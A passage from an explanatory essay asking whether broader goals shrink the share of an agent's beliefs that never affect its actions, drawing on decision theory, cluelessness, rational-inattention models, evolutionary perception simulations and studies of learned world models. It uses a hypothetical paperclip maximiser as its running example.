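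Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, recommending that an agent give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something big enough. It may be timid, sometimes recommending against a slightly lower chance of success however much larger the prize becomes. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. For an agent that maximises expected value, being timid means having an upper limit on the value it assigns to outcomes.

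One objection to timidity is that it makes choices depend on remote places. Suppose n people will live in an unreachable galaxy with probability p, whatever the agent does. The agent can choose plan B or plan C.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the unreachable galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that plan B adds here | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives that plan C adds here | N | 0 | 0 |

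N is a trillion times n, and q is less than a trillionth of p. Plan C therefore offers a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability. But it adds them only if the n distant people exist. If n lives already come close enough to the ceiling, the extra lives add almost no value. Plan B adds its lives where there would otherwise be none. An agent with a ceiling can therefore prefer B, though it would choose C if it knew the distant galaxy was empty.

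This example requires a link between what happens in the distant galaxy and whether plan C works. A general fact, such as how easily life takes hold on a planet, could create such a link. The distant lives would then be relevant even to the goal in the last row of the paperclip table.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) uses this kind of dependence to defend fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events they don't affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and that fanaticism is easier to accept than that dependence. His argument is a version of the Egyptology objection, applied to theories on which agents shouldn't pursue tiny chances of huge payoffs.

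In one version of the argument, Wilkinson adds the same uncertain background, such as the unknown amount of good in ancient Egypt, to both a safe option and a long shot. If the background is uncertain enough and the long shot has a higher expected value, the long shot can become at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total amount of good, and more likely to reach some totals. It is then hard to deny that the long shot is better. An agent that would take the safe option without the background must either let its uncertainty about Egypt change its choice or accept that the long shot was better all along.

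But the requirement that unaffected events never matter can't hold without exception. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines both of the arguments from remote events in this debate, and Wilkinson sets out the problem Russell found. The problem uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected payoff is infinite.

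Suppose option H lets the agent play the game if a coin lands heads, and option T lets it play if the coin lands tails. The two are equally good. Now suppose that a distant galaxy gains whatever the game pays if the same coin lands heads. With H, the total is zero half of the time and otherwise double what the game pays (4, 8, 16 and so on). With T, the total is always what one game pays, which is 2 half of the time and otherwise 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities as under H. T is now better, although the agent's choice doesn't affect what the galaxy gains.

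Wilkinson solves this by requiring only that events unconnected with the agent's options shouldn't matter. The exception probably matters little in practice for an agent behind a cosmic horizon. To face a choice like this, the agent would need a chance of arbitrarily large payoffs from its own actions, but it can reach only about 20 billion galaxies.

Facts about unreachable places are therefore idle for an agent with an unbounded additive goal, but they may be relevant if the goal has a ceiling. An agent that wants a trillion paperclips to exist somewhere has a reason to ask how many already exist beyond the horizon, but it would have no such reason if it wanted as many as possible. The argument for a shrinking idle share suggests the opposite, because one of its steps was that the further a goal is from saturation, the more things can help or hinder it.

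### Correlated decisions

The algebra for additive goals rests on the assumption that what happens in unreachable places doesn't depend on the agent's act. This assumption can fail under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own act as evidence. If there are agents beyond the horizon that reason in much the same way as this agent, its choice is evidence about what they choose. Caspar Oesterheld developed this argument in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), and people now often call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

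For an evidential agent, the difference between acts a and b is

(E[R | a] − E[R | b]) + (E[K | a] − E[K | b]).

The second part is zero only if the agent's choice gives it no evidence about K. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can make either 10 paperclips or 8 paperclips and 8 staples. Suppose also that n agents it cannot affect want only staples, and each can make either 10 staples or 8 staples and 8 paperclips. Let d be how much more likely the maximiser thinks each of them is to make both products if it makes both itself. If it makes both, it makes 2 fewer paperclips here but expects 8nd more elsewhere.

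With one distant agent, making both is worthwhile if d is more than 25 per cent. With 1,000 of them, the threshold falls to 0.025 per cent. So the maximiser's beliefs about how many such agents exist can change what it does, even though its goal is additive and has no ceiling. Its beliefs about what they want matter too, because it would gain nothing from making staples if they wanted string.

A causal decision theorist would reply that this confuses evidence with influence, and that the evidential agent is giving up two paperclips for good news about a place it can't affect. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, and nothing the maximiser does here can cause anyone beyond the horizon to make a paperclip. K is therefore the same for both acts and cancels as before, so the maximiser gets two more paperclips by making ten here, whatever those agents do.

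The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of the evidential approach point out that agents who follow it can do better as a group. With one distant agent, for example, there will be 16 paperclips and 16 staples if both agents make both products, but only 10 of each if both follow causal decision theory. The causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that neither agent can bring about the better outcome by acting alone. The gain also depends on the number of distant agents. With 1,000 of them, there would be 8,008 staples if everyone made both products, but 10,000 if everyone followed causal decision theory, so the maximiser would have less reason to expect the others to make both.

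Even an evidential agent may learn very little about similar agents from its choice. If it already knows how it reasons and which way it is leaning, it may be able to predict them as well before choosing as after, and d would be close to zero. With enough distant agents, a tiny d could still matter, but the agent would have to estimate both d and n without ever being able to check either.

The reply from correlated decisions also makes only some distant facts relevant. An evidential maximiser may need to know how many similar agents there are, what they want and what they can make, but it would have no use for the number of moons in their sky.

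## Counterexamples from facts too unpredictable or too costly to use

An agent can't affect a galaxy beyond its horizon, so it can usually ignore what happens there. But many facts about its own surroundings may be no more useful. Some affect the future in ways the agent can't predict, and others would take more effort to use than they are worth.

### Sensitive dependence

The position of one air molecule was a doubtful entry in the table of six facts, because it may have large effects. Small differences in the atmosphere's present state grow into large ones later, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If a difference doubled every day, it would be about a billion times as large after 30 days. Two planets that differed only in the position of one molecule might therefore have different weather weeks or months later.

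This rapid growth also makes the molecule's position very hard to use. If errors double every day, an agent that halves all its measurement errors can forecast only one day further ahead, and forecasting ten days further would take measurements about a thousand times as precise. The agent would also have to measure the other molecules, since they affect the weather as much as this one does. If it learns only that this molecule is slightly further to the left, it has no more reason than before to think that launching a probe on Monday instead of Tuesday would cause a storm.

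A fact can affect how an agent's actions turn out even if the agent's belief about that fact doesn't affect which action it chooses. For example, the position of a single molecule may determine whether a Monday launch or a Tuesday launch will turn out better. But the agent picks the launch that its world model ranks higher, and changing its belief about the molecule's position doesn't change that ranking.

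An agent with much greater powers of prediction might well find a use for the molecule's position. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney imagines someone with ordinary human abilities who knows the objective chance that any action will have any given consequence. He argues that this person would have vast influence. They could write a book of instructions for important people, with enough new scientific discoveries in it to convince those people to follow it. A long horizon would also help an agent use the molecule's position, since a molecule probably can't change the weather within a single warehouse shift. A broad goal would not help an agent that lacked this foresight.

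### Simple cluelessness

Moral philosophers discuss a closely related problem. James Lenman argued in 2000 that the unforeseeable effects of acts undermine any attempt to choose acts by their consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he reasons that acts that affect which people come to exist normally have massive and inscrutable effects. A great many seemingly trivial acts help to bring such acts about, so the foreseeable effects are only "a drop in the ocean".

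Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. Both people then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and they delay or speed up others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does is partly an effect of the decision to stop.

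Greaves argues that these effects neither die away over time nor fully cancel out. The number of people whose identity depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. Good and bad effects do partly cancel, but if each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total still grows with the square root of n. After 10,000 such effects, the total is on average about 80 units away from zero.

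However, the effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The difference in expected value between acts A₁ and A₂ is

(difference from foreseeable effects) + Σₑ [P(e | A₁) − P(e | A₂)] V(e),

where the sum covers the unforeseeable effects e and V(e) is the value of each. If the agent thinks each effect equally likely after either act, every bracket is zero and the agent can choose on the foreseeable effects alone. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and considers them harmless. The air molecule belongs here, because the agent has no reason to expect its effects to favour either launch.

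Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than another. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. Dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives a credence of one half that the book is red, but dividing them into a dozen colours gives one twelfth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but replies that some restricted version must be right, since people rely on one when they give even odds to heads and tails on a coin they know nothing about, and statisticians rely on one when they analyse medical trials.

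Without such a principle, nobody could fault an agent for being 90 per cent confident that a Monday launch will cause a storm if the molecule is on the left, and equally confident that a Tuesday launch will cause one if the molecule is on the right. The agent's belief about the molecule would then change what it does, though for no good reason. A low idle share can therefore be a sign of arbitrary beliefs as well as useful ones.

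### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks unforeseeable effects pose a real problem when an agent has some reasons to expect better ones from one act, other reasons to expect better ones from another, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators estimate how many deaths of young children the nets prevent, but preventing deaths also affects population size for generations, and these later effects could outweigh the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they don't come in matching pairs as the stories about dictators do.

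The paperclip maximiser would face similar cases. Suppose it can teach people a cheaper way to make steel, which may make them better trading partners or more dangerous rivals. Its beliefs about human psychology and history bear on this choice, because it would choose differently if it became sure that people would stay friendly. So complex cluelessness doesn't make beliefs about the disputed question idle.

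Unpredictability can also make other beliefs idle for now. Greaves considers whether an agent that can't predict the later effects of its acts should have a set of credence functions instead of one. On the most permissive rule she considers, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function in the set. Suppose teaching people brings a direct gain of 10 units, and the agent's credence functions put the value of the later effects anywhere from −50 to +50. The net value then ranges from −40 to +60, so the agent may either teach them or refuse. If it learns that the direct gain is 12 units, the range becomes −38 to +62 and both acts are still permissible. The size of the direct gain doesn't affect what the rule permits until it exceeds 50 units or the agent narrows the range of later effects. An agent might still use the extra two units to break the tie.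 Greaves also describes a sceptical response, on which a rational agent settles on a single credence function, and then even a small gain could change its choice.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, an agent can't be confident that symmetry lets it set aside effects like the molecule's.

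### How influence decays

Later events may also undo an agent's influence on the far future. Tarsney models these as "exogenous nullifying events". Suppose a philanthropic organisation spends $1 million on research into pandemic risks, which makes civilisation slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway. Or, if civilisation does die out in that time, another intelligent species might later evolve or arrive from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters whether civilisation survived those first thousand years.

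If nullifying events happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). Tarsney weighs this decay against the growth of civilisation's potential value, which in one of his models increases with the cube of time as civilisation spreads through space. The chance multiplied by the value is then proportional to t³e^(−rt), which rises until t = 3/r and then falls toward zero.

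A note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* puts the critical value of r at about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Below that rate, the research has a higher expected value than spending the money on public health now. At the critical rate, the product peaks after about 22,000 years, and the chance that the difference lasts a million years is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. An agent with no end date might therefore choose much as it would with one. Facts that bear on its choice only through the effects of its present acts in a million years would have almost no effect on that choice unless the stakes grew fast enough to offset the decay.

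How fast influence decays depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney accepts that some trivial differences last a very long time. If someone buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it will probably still be there in a million years. He sets such cases aside as unimportant. But if the object is a paperclip, the maximiser has achieved what it wanted, and its beliefs about corrosion and geology helped it do so. The maximiser may also still be there to repair any damage. Decay therefore limits the use of facts about passing conditions more than the use of facts about what lasts.

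### Summaries at a distance

John Wentworth's Telephone Theorem (2021) concerns how much information about one part of the world can reach a distant part. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player has a 1 per cent chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard. The probability that the message matches the original after n whispers is ½(1 + 0.98ⁿ), which is about 57 per cent for 100 whispers and barely above 50 per cent for 500.

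Let M₀ be the original message, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the layers it passes through. These might be shells of air around a hot toaster, or the states of a gas at successive moments. Each layer depends on M₀ only through the layer before it, so information about M₀ can never increase along the chain and must level off, perhaps at zero. The theorem is that, in the limit, all the remaining information is carried by quantities that each layer passes on exactly, so that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

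In a sealed and insulated box of gas, collisions keep changing the molecules' positions and velocities, but the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. These three quantities determine the temperature and pressure, so someone who wants to predict the temperature and pressure next year needs only these three numbers, even though a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules.

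This is consistent with sensitive dependence, because an effect can reach a distant place without carrying usable information there. A molecule's effects grow with time, but they also mix with the effects of every other molecule. Nobody could work out where the molecule had been by measuring next month's weather, or predict that weather by knowing only where the molecule had been.

On this view, facts can become less relevant when an agent's goals are further away in time or space. A driver about to enter a junction needs to know where each car in it is, but if she is planning to drive through it in three hours, she only needs to know how busy it usually is. Similarly, an agent that wants to affect something a million light years away may find that only a few features of its present surroundings help it predict the result.

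However, the theorem is weaker than this conclusion. It describes a limit, so it gives no distance at which details stop mattering. It also doesn't prove that the surviving summary is small. Starlight can carry a detailed image across many light years, and a well-kept archive can preserve billions of bits for centuries. Copying also helps, because the average of many noisy copies can preserve a quantity that no single copy preserves. An agent that chooses what to record and how often to copy it can therefore send a lot of detail far away.

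An agent that rearranges matter also needs detailed information about each place where it works. A machine that turns an asteroid into wire needs data on where the iron is. If the paperclip maximiser had such machines in many galaxies, it would be using an enormous number of local facts at any moment.

But each machine can look up the local facts when it arrives, so an early map of the iron in one asteroid can be idle, like a belief about alloys that later tests will replace. The maximiser may still need to know roughly how much iron a region contains before sending a machine, because this affects whether the journey is worthwhile. This reply doesn't cover details that the agent needs before it can look, such as whether the iron is in veins or grains if the two need different tools. Looking things up also takes time and energy.

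### The cost of attention

A fact that would improve a choice may still not be worth the effort of using it. The economist Xavier Gabaix observes in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014) that, in principle, thousands of considerations bear on any decision. His examples include interest rates in Hungary, recent progress in plastics and the state of the Amazon forest. He models a person who discards most of them and acts on a simplified picture of the world.

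Suppose the best action depends on many independent quantities, each expressed as a deviation from its usual value. For each quantity, the agent chooses a level of attention m between 0 and 1 and acts as if the deviation were m times its true size. With no attention it assumes the usual value, and with full attention it uses the true one. If the agent's loss is half the square of the error in its action, the expected loss from one quantity is ½(1 − m)²s. Here s is the fact's importance, which is the variance of the quantity multiplied by the square of its effect on the best action. If attention costs k per unit, the agent minimises

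½(1 − m)²s + km.

The derivative with respect to m is k − (1 − m)s, which is zero when m = 1 − k/s. If k is greater than s, this value of m is negative, and the agent does best to pay no attention at all. The rule is therefore

m = max(0, 1 − k/s).

Suppose there are 10,000 facts, the fact with rank i has importance 1/i, and k is 0.01. The most important fact gets 99 per cent of full attention, the 50th gets half, and the 100th gets none. The agent attends to 99 facts and ignores the rest, about 99 per cent of the total. If a broader goal makes every fact ten times as important, the agent attends to 999 facts and still ignores about 90 per cent.

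The share of facts the agent ignores reaches zero only if even the least important fact is worth more than the effort of attending to it. In this example, that would happen if every fact became slightly more than 100 times as important, or if the effort fell below 0.0001. Both cases assume that the number of facts stays fixed and that every fact has some importance to begin with.

The ignored facts can matter a great deal as a group. In the original example, the agent loses at most 0.005 by ignoring any one of them, so each is nearly idle if we tolerate a loss of that size. But it loses about 2.3 by ignoring all 9,901, nearly half of what it would lose by ignoring everything. It still ignores them because attending fully to all of them would take effort equivalent to a loss of 99.

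The rule also depends on how the cost rises with attention. Gabaix allows the cost to be proportional to any power of m, including a fixed cost for giving a fact any attention. With a fixed cost of 0.01, the agent would give full attention to 49 facts and none to the rest. But if the cost were km², a small amount of attention would have almost no cost, and the best level would be m = s/(s + 2k). This is above zero for every fact with any importance, though the 10,000th fact would get only 0.5 per cent of full attention. The ignored share would then be zero for both narrow and broad goals.

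Rational inattention, an approach that Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, puts the price on information. Lecture notes from Columbia University list it among models that keep the agent's objective and add a cost of acquiring or processing information. Suppose the agent sees each quantity through noise, and m is the share of the quantity's variance that the signal removes. If the quantities and the noise follow normal distributions, the agent minimises

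½(1 − m)s + ½k ln(1 / (1 − m)),

where k is now the price of one unit of information (about 1.44 bits). The solution is again m = max(0, 1 − k/s). Gabaix considers models with noisy signals too complicated for most purposes, but in this simple case they lead to the same 99 facts.

### Budgets and big worlds

An agent may have a fixed amount of attention rather than a penalty for each unit it uses. In the first example, where the penalty is 0.01 per unit, the agent uses 49.5 units on the 99 facts it attends to. If every fact became ten times as important and the agent still had 49.5 units, the best way to divide them would be the same, so it would still ignore 99 per cent of the facts. A broader goal would reduce the ignored share only if it made the facts more equal in importance. If all 10,000 were equally important, the agent would do best to spread its attention evenly, at about 0.005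 units per fact.

The big-world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, holds that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. With limited resources, the agent can't represent everything that matters, however well it learns. An agent with an open-ended goal may acquire more resources, but it also has more of the world to deal with.

How much this matters depends on whether the facts are general or local. The paperclip maximiser can use the melting point of steel wherever it makes wire, so this fact becomes more important as its operations grow. The position of a boulder matters only near the boulder. Suppose there are 10,000 general facts, and each one's importance is the number of regions the agent works in divided by the fact's rank. Each region also has 10,000 local facts, each with importance 1/rank, and attention to any fact carries a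 penalty of 0.01 per unit.

| Regions | General facts in use | Local facts in use | Share of all facts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 of 10,000 | 99 of 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 999 of 10,000 | 990 of 100,000 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 9,999 of 10,000 | 9,900 of 1 million | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | All 10,000 | 99,000 of 10 million | 98.9% |

The agent soon finds a use for every general fact, as expected from the argument for a shrinking idle share. But the number of local facts grows with its territory, and it keeps ignoring 99 per cent of them. The overall idle share falls slightly and then rises again. The strong form of the argument is therefore much more plausible for general facts, such as the laws of metallurgy, than for local facts, such as the positions of boulders.

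### Idle beliefs and missing beliefs

An agent may have no belief about a fact it ignores, so an ignored fact isn't necessarily an idle belief. In the first example, 99 per cent of the agent's beliefs are idle if it stores the exact value of all 10,000 facts, but none are if it stores only the 99 it uses, as with a router that stores only its road map.

The agent could also store a rough default for each ignored fact. In Gabaix's model, an agent that pays no attention to a price acts as if the price were at its default, and his *Online Appendix for “A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality”* (2014) explains that the default is typically the expected value. This default affects what the agent does. If it thinks copper usually costs twice what it does, it will buy too little, even though it never checks the current price. Counted this way, the agent has 10,000 beliefs, and all of them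 bear on its actions.

To decide what to ignore, the agent also has to estimate how important each fact is. These estimates affect its actions too, since it would start checking copper prices if it thought they varied enough to matter. One rough estimate can cover a whole class of facts, such as the positions of all the boulders on a planet it will never mine, so the agent doesn't need 10,000 separate ones.

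Philosophers disagree about whether it would be good to fill these gaps. Gilbert Harman (1986) held that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (Grimm 2008) discusses the opposing view, held by Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, that believing a truth always has some value, however trivial the truth. They think other interests usually outweigh that value, and Kvanvig stresses that people are finite. Grimm replies that memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, or counting the 53 motes of dust on a desk has no such value. He adds that immortality would be a dreary prospect if counting motes ever came to seem worth doing for its own sake.

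An agent that wants only paperclips has no interest in truth for its own sake, so this dispute doesn't settle what it should know. But the dispute is relevant to the case where attention uses no resources. The agent would then attend to every fact that mattered at all to its goal, but it would still have no reason to count the motes unless their number affected how many paperclips it could make.

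Grimm also points out that anyone can generate endless truths by joining beliefs together with "and", or by joining a belief to any proposition with "or". If each of these counts as a separate fact, every finite agent ignores almost all of them, and no goal could reduce the share it ignores. But most of these truths add nothing useful. A driver who knows that the bridge is closed learns nothing helpful from "the bridge is closed or Jupiter has twelve moons".

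Treanor argues in *The Proper Work of the Intellect* that philosophers usually measure how much truth someone has by counting true beliefs, as if each contributed equally, and that this is deeply mistaken. The figure of 99 per cent for ignored facts depends on the same kind of counting. If we weight each fact by its importance, the agent in the first example ignores only 47 per cent of the total, or 24 per cent if every fact is ten times as important. The weak form of the argument does better on this measure because the facts still ignored are the least important.

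Whether an agent ends up with idle beliefs or gaps also depends on how it gets its world model. The online essay *More accurate models can be worse* considers AI systems in which one part learns to predict the world and another uses those predictions to act. Developers often train the first part for accuracy alone. The essay compares such a model to a book that lists the home of everyone in a city. The book contains more information than a tourist map but is useless to a hungry tourist because it shows no restaurants.

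Extra accuracy does not always help, even on average over many goals. In the essay's second example, a prisoner in a room with a deadly trap gives up the book about the city for a library about the trap. The library contains more information, but the password to the door was in the book. Since most goals require staying alive, the prisoner is worse off for almost any goal. A reader of the essay suggested training the agent's predictive part on the questions whose answers its acting part will use. An agent built this way would store fewer useless facts, but its designers would have to know those questions in advance.

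## Simulations and experiments with narrow and broad agents

One could test whether the share of idle beliefs shrinks as goals broaden by giving one kind of agent a broader goal and measuring how much of its world model still never affects its actions. The closest published tests are computer simulations of evolution, in which simple creatures reproduce according to how well their perception serves them. Some of these simulations vary the number of goals a creature has. Experiments with trained AI systems mostly keep the goal fixed and test whether a system that performs well also has an accurate model.

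### Creatures with one payoff

Many vision researchers think evolution favours accurate perception, since a creature that sees what is really there should do better. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested this in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, using games in which different ways of perceiving compete.

In the simplest game, each of three territories holds some amount of food, say between 1 and 100 units. One kind of agent sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. The other sees only green, for a territory with more food than some threshold, or red. It takes a green territory if there is one. Exact perception takes longer, so the agent that sees colours chooses first when the two kinds meet. When two agents of the same kind meet, chance decides who goes first. With the best threshold, which is 58, the rules of the game give these average amounts of food:

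| | Rival sees exact amounts | Rival sees colours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees exact amounts | 63.0 | 55.1 |
| Agent sees colours | 69.7 | 59.1 |

Agents that see colours do better against either kind of rival, so they would take over the population even if exact perception used no extra energy. Their whole advantage is that they choose faster, and an agent with exact perception would average 75.5 if it could choose first. This game is therefore about the effort of acquiring information, like Gabaix's model of attention, and has little to do with how broad a goal is.

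Another result from Mark and colleagues does depend on the goal. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where an icon helps the user open a file without resembling anything in the hardware. Perception that works as an "interface" groups things by how useful they are, so too little and too much of something look the same if they are equally bad. They report that such interfaces can drive accurate perception to extinction.

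Prakash and colleagues extended the result to a broad range of conditions in 2021. In *Between Interface and Truth*, a mathematical paper on the dispute, Dalla Riva explains that an agent with few percepts wastes any that it uses to mark differences that don't affect its payoff. An earlier paper by Prakash and colleagues showed that payoffs rarely follow the order of the underlying quantity when there are many possible states. For example, if a quantity could take 11 values and every ranking of their payoffs were equally likely, the chance that the payoffs would rise or fall steadily with the quantity would be about one in 20 million.

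The agents in all this work have a single fixed payoff, so it varies neither the breadth of the goal nor its horizon.

### Creatures with several payoffs

Real animals have many goals, and Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, argue that this changes the result. They imagine a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. Here is a version with invented numbers:

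| Pool | Value for eggs | Value for food |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 10 |
| Moderately salty | 10 | 5 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 |

A frog that only lays eggs just needs to know whether a pool is good or bad for laying. It can see fresh and very salty pools as equally "bad" and still get a payoff of 10 every time. If the frog also has to eat, this perception doesn't help it find food. To a hungry frog, a "bad" pool is worth either 10 or nothing, which averages 5 if the two are equally common, and a "good" pool is also worth 5. A frog that perceives how salty the water is can get 10 for either goal.

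If the frog had known the salinity of every pool from the start, its knowledge of the difference between fresh and very salty water would have been idle until it had to eat as well as lay eggs. A broader goal can therefore shrink the idle share of a model even when the model stays the same.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated agents that saw 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green. Each agent made 100 choices per generation. It always knew which payoff applied and chose the colour worth more under it. Agents that collected more left more offspring, with occasional random changes in which quantities looked red. Perception counted as accurate if a single line separated the reds from the greens. The table shows how often accurate perception was the most common kind after 1,500 generations, in 1,000 runs for each number of payoffs.

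| Number of payoffs | Runs in which accurate perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8 per cent were mostly accidents, in which the most valuable quantities happened to lie at one end of the scale.

Going from one payoff to five made little difference, probably because payoffs drawn at random were often alike. In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used only two payoffs and varied how much they overlapped. Accurate perception won in about 10 per cent of runs when the payoffs were nearly identical, in 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and in every run when they overlapped by about a tenth. So two very different goals can favour accurate perception more than a hundred similar ones. The paperclip maximiser's smaller goals may be numerous but much alike, in which case their number alone may not favour accurate perception.

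These simulations vary breadth but not horizon, since every choice gets its payoff immediately. They also don't measure what share of an agent's beliefs is idle. An agent that sees two colours makes one distinction, and it uses that distinction whether it has one payoff or 2,000. Adding payoffs changes which distinction it makes. Even the accurate agents usually couldn't tell a quantity of 1 from a quantity of 5. A simulation that could show idle beliefs becoming useful would have to start with agents that can tell all 11 quantities apart.

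The result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption for human vision by noting that illusions persist after people recognize them, though they accept that the claim is controversial. They also expect the result to disappear if an agent can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, because each task could then have its own percept. For the frog, the underlying quantity could be recovered from separate percepts for "good for eggs" and "good for food", since only a fresh pool is bad for eggs and good for food. An agent that never combined the two percepts would still have no use for the underlying quantity.

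Dalla Riva proves a general version of the point about the frog. If an agent must use one fixed way of perceiving for many tasks, the best one distinguishes two states whenever a task the agent sometimes faces gives them different values, and can otherwise merge them without loss. Adding tasks can therefore increase the number of distinctions the agent needs, but never reduce it.

The loss in this theorem is the squared error in the agent's estimate of what a state is worth. If the three pools are equally common and the frog is looking for food a fraction q of the time, merging the fresh and very salty pools into one percept adds 16.7q to its average loss. A distinction that matters for one choice in a thousand reduces the average loss by a thousandth as much as one that matters every time. When an agent has too few percepts to make every distinction, these rare ones are among the first it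 loses.

The theorem supports the weak form of the argument for a fixed world and a growing set of tasks. It supports the strong form only if every pair of states differs in value on some task. Under the theorem, a distinction is also necessary if it improves an estimate, even when no choice depends on that estimate. For example, the number of reachable galaxies would count as necessary but could still have no effect on the agent's actions.

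The simulations and the theorem don't show that a learner will model whatever would be useful to it. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* (Gureckis) describes two experiments that varied how much people stood to gain from learning the causal structure of a changing environment. People did not build causal representations. The argument for a shrinking share of idle beliefs assumes a competent agent, and people may be far from competent at an unfamiliar task.

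### Good performance from a bad model

Experiments with trained systems have mostly asked whether good performance requires an accurate model. An early example is MuZero, a game-playing program that plans its moves with a model it learns during training. The model needs to capture only what matters for choosing a move, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He et al., 2024) examined this model. According to the summary in *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), it was accurate for the kind of play it had trained on but poor for policies it hadn't seen. MuZero could play well despite those errors as long as it kept to its own way of playing. He et al. did not vary how many goals the program had.

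Also in 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave good directions, but the street map implied by its answers was incoherent, and its directions got worse when it had to handle detours. A false street in that map doesn't affect the directions if no route uses it. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues adapted a network that predicted the paths of planets well to related physics problems, and found that it did not apply Newton's laws. Both studies exposed errors by changing the task after training. Neither compared networks trained for narrow and broad goals, so they can't show whether broader training would have removed the errors.

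*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between forecasting and understanding in later language models. The study tested 11 models on 475 simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. Each model read reports of a game and forecast how it would continue. It also had to infer hidden facts, such as which civilisation was most aggressive, and predict what would change if someone altered the game, for example by adding money to a treasury. Li and colleagues could check the last kind of prediction by running the same game with and without the alteration.

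The best forecasters were not consistently the best at the other two tasks. Most models predicted the direction of a change better than chance, but they got its size badly wrong. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0, nine of the 11 scored below −0.3 when they had access to reports on every civilisation. Their forecasts shifted too much, moving as far after a dummy alteration as after a real one.

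Such errors would do little harm to a system that only had to forecast, but they would matter to one that had to decide what to alter, because it would base its choices on exaggerated effects. Li and colleagues also let agents play using advice from the models, and forecasting skill alone did not identify which advice was useful. They varied what the models had to predict, but not the breadth or time horizon of a goal.

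### Errors in relevant and irrelevant places

Wang and colleagues separated relevant errors from irrelevant ones in a world small enough to solve exactly. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant: the agent's position (two numbers), the key's position (two), whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six affect neither the reward nor anything that leads to it. They describe a colour that stays the same throughout an attempt, a switch that flips at every step, and the positions of two objects (two numbers each), one that wanders at random and one that jumps to a random place at every step.

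To measure relevance, Wang and colleagues first calculated V\*(s), the value of each state s to an agent that plays perfectly from there. The weight of the j-th number is

wⱼ = E | V\*(s with number j changed) − V\*(s) |,

which is the average change in value when that number alone changes. They estimated it from 3,000 states and scaled the weights to add up to one. The agent's position received about half of the total weight, the key's position about a quarter, and carrying the key and the door the rest. The other six numbers each received exactly zero.

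Wang and colleagues use these weights to calculate what they call decision-relevant prediction error. This is the average squared error in a model's predictions over ten steps, with each number's error multiplied by its weight. Total error is the same average with all twelve numbers weighted equally.

They then built 48 models by adding random noise to a perfect simulator, and had the same planner use each one. The planner looked four steps ahead, took the first step of the best plan, and then planned again. The table shows six of the models. Noise on the relevant numbers is measured in grid cells. The other numbers each run from 0 to 1, and their noise is measured on that scale.

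| Noise on relevant numbers | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| None | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| None | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.1 | None | 0.030 | 0.018 | 97% |
| 0.2 | None | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
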